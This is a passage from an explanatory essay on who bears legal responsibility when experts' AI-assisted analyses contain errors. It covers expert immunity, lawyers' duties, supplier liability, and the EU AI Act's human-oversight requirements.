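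American states differ on whether a client can sue its own expert. Washington's Supreme Court gave a hired expert immunity in 1989. Ten years later, in *LLMD of Michigan v. Jackson-Cross*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed a client to sue over a calculation of lost profits after cross-examination had exposed an arithmetical error. It distinguished careless preparation from an opinion that merely proved unwelcome or unpersuasive. Dropping 360 people by accident would count as careless, but choosing the median over the mean probably would not.

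An English court can also order experts to pay legal costs if they caused significant expense through flagrant, reckless disregard of their duties to the court. An economist who made an honest mistake in reading the code would probably not have to pay.

Professional discipline depends on whether the expert has a regulator. Roy Meadow, a British paediatrician, testified in 1999 at the trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died. He told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from multiplying 1 in 8,543 by itself, which is valid only if a first death does not make a second more likely. The jury convicted Clark, and she spent more than three years in prison before the Court of Appeal cleared her. The General Medical Council struck Meadow off the medical register in 2005. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2006 that expert witnesses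 have no immunity from discipline, although a majority thought his errors did not amount to serious professional misconduct. Economists and data scientists generally don't need a licence, so many of the people who produce automated analyses have no comparable regulator.

### What the lawyer answers for

The *Kohls* judge reminded the state's lawyers that Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives them a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for what they file. She suggested that a reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output. She did not penalise the lawyers, who said they had not known about the false references.

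Such an inquiry is easier for references than for numbers. Under a Florida rule in force since June 2026, a person who signs a filing states that its legal authorities exist and its citations are accurate, and a judge can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal if they are not, as Minerva26 reports. The rule covers an invented case but not a real payroll table with 360 people missing, although other duties might cover that.

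A lawyer without statistical training cannot be expected to find every flaw in a regression. But the lawyer in the pay case could have compared 1,000 employees with 640, and knew better than anyone whether the economist had the full file. Lawyers bear more responsibility if they wrote the prompts, chose the favourable run or refused to pay for a check. In England, a judge can make lawyers personally pay costs that they caused by improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. A client may also sue the lawyer for negligence.

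### Employers and software suppliers

An expert often works for a consulting firm, which chooses the software, sets the deadline and decides how many hours to bill. If an employee is negligent at work, the employer is usually liable as well, and it is more likely to have the money or insurance to pay. This gives the firm a reason to have a second analyst check important figures. That reason is weaker if the only result of an error is that one client loses a case and never learns why.

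The supplier usually bears the least liability, although it knows the most about the tool. In its contract, it typically tells users to verify the output and limits what they can recover. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in standard terms. Even then, a general-purpose assistant that misinterpreted a vague question about pay may not have been defective, since the supplier never promised that it could identify which employees a particular legal claim covers. A client would have a better argument against the maker of a forensic program sold for one purpose with a stated error rate that proved false.

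The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses such as a lost lawsuit.

### The EU's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers, mainly the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

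High-risk systems include those intended to help judges research or interpret facts and law, and those that police or prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. These duties would usually not apply to an economist hired by one side in a private pay dispute, who works for neither the court nor the police or prosecutors. They might apply to a court-appointed expert, common in France and Germany, who uses a system intended for interpreting evidence. Courts have yet to decide such questions. The Act can also cover someone outside the EU if a system's output is used in the EU.

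The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed earlier that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the systems used in courts and policing.

### Blame without the means to check

A firm can put a person's name on a report without giving that person any real chance to find errors in it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system that other people designed and control fails.

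The objection is hard to dismiss. In the CSIRO experiment described earlier, people with the full article took about 46 seconds to check each simple fact and still missed about a quarter of the errors. At that speed, checking 200 figures takes more than two and a half hours, so a junior analyst whose manager allows one hour cannot check them all. More time would not help a laboratory analyst who has no access to a DNA program's code. The sub-postmasters in the Horizon scandal had to answer for shortfalls in their accounts while the Post Office and its supplier held the records of the software's faults.

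It is a poor defence for most of the experts in the cases above. Ranson charged $770 an hour and had told the court that the standard analysis was too expensive. Hancock had reference-checking software and did not use it. Autenrieth's report cost $90,000. Chen deserves the most sympathy, because a lawyer using Claude introduced the false title into her declaration, although the lawyers say she reviewed the text before they filed it.

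If everyone who lacked time were excused, firms could avoid liability by keeping their reviewers busy. In some of the accountability experiments, people also checked automation more carefully when they had to answer for their accuracy. It makes more sense to hold people responsible for what they could have checked, and to hold whoever denied them the time or access responsible for the rest. Negligence law already does some of this, because courts compare a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. The decision to exclude evidence doesn't depend on who is to blame, because the evidence is equally unreliable either way.

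Article 26 of the AI Act follows the same principle by requiring organisations to give overseers authority and support as well as a title. Most expert evidence has no equivalent rule, so the expert's contract has to provide the protection. Before agreeing to sign, an expert can insist on seeing the full payroll, the prompts and the code, and on enough paid hours to check them. Independent experts can refuse work without these terms. Employees of a consulting firm may find that harder, but they can still state in the report which figures they checked and which they did not.
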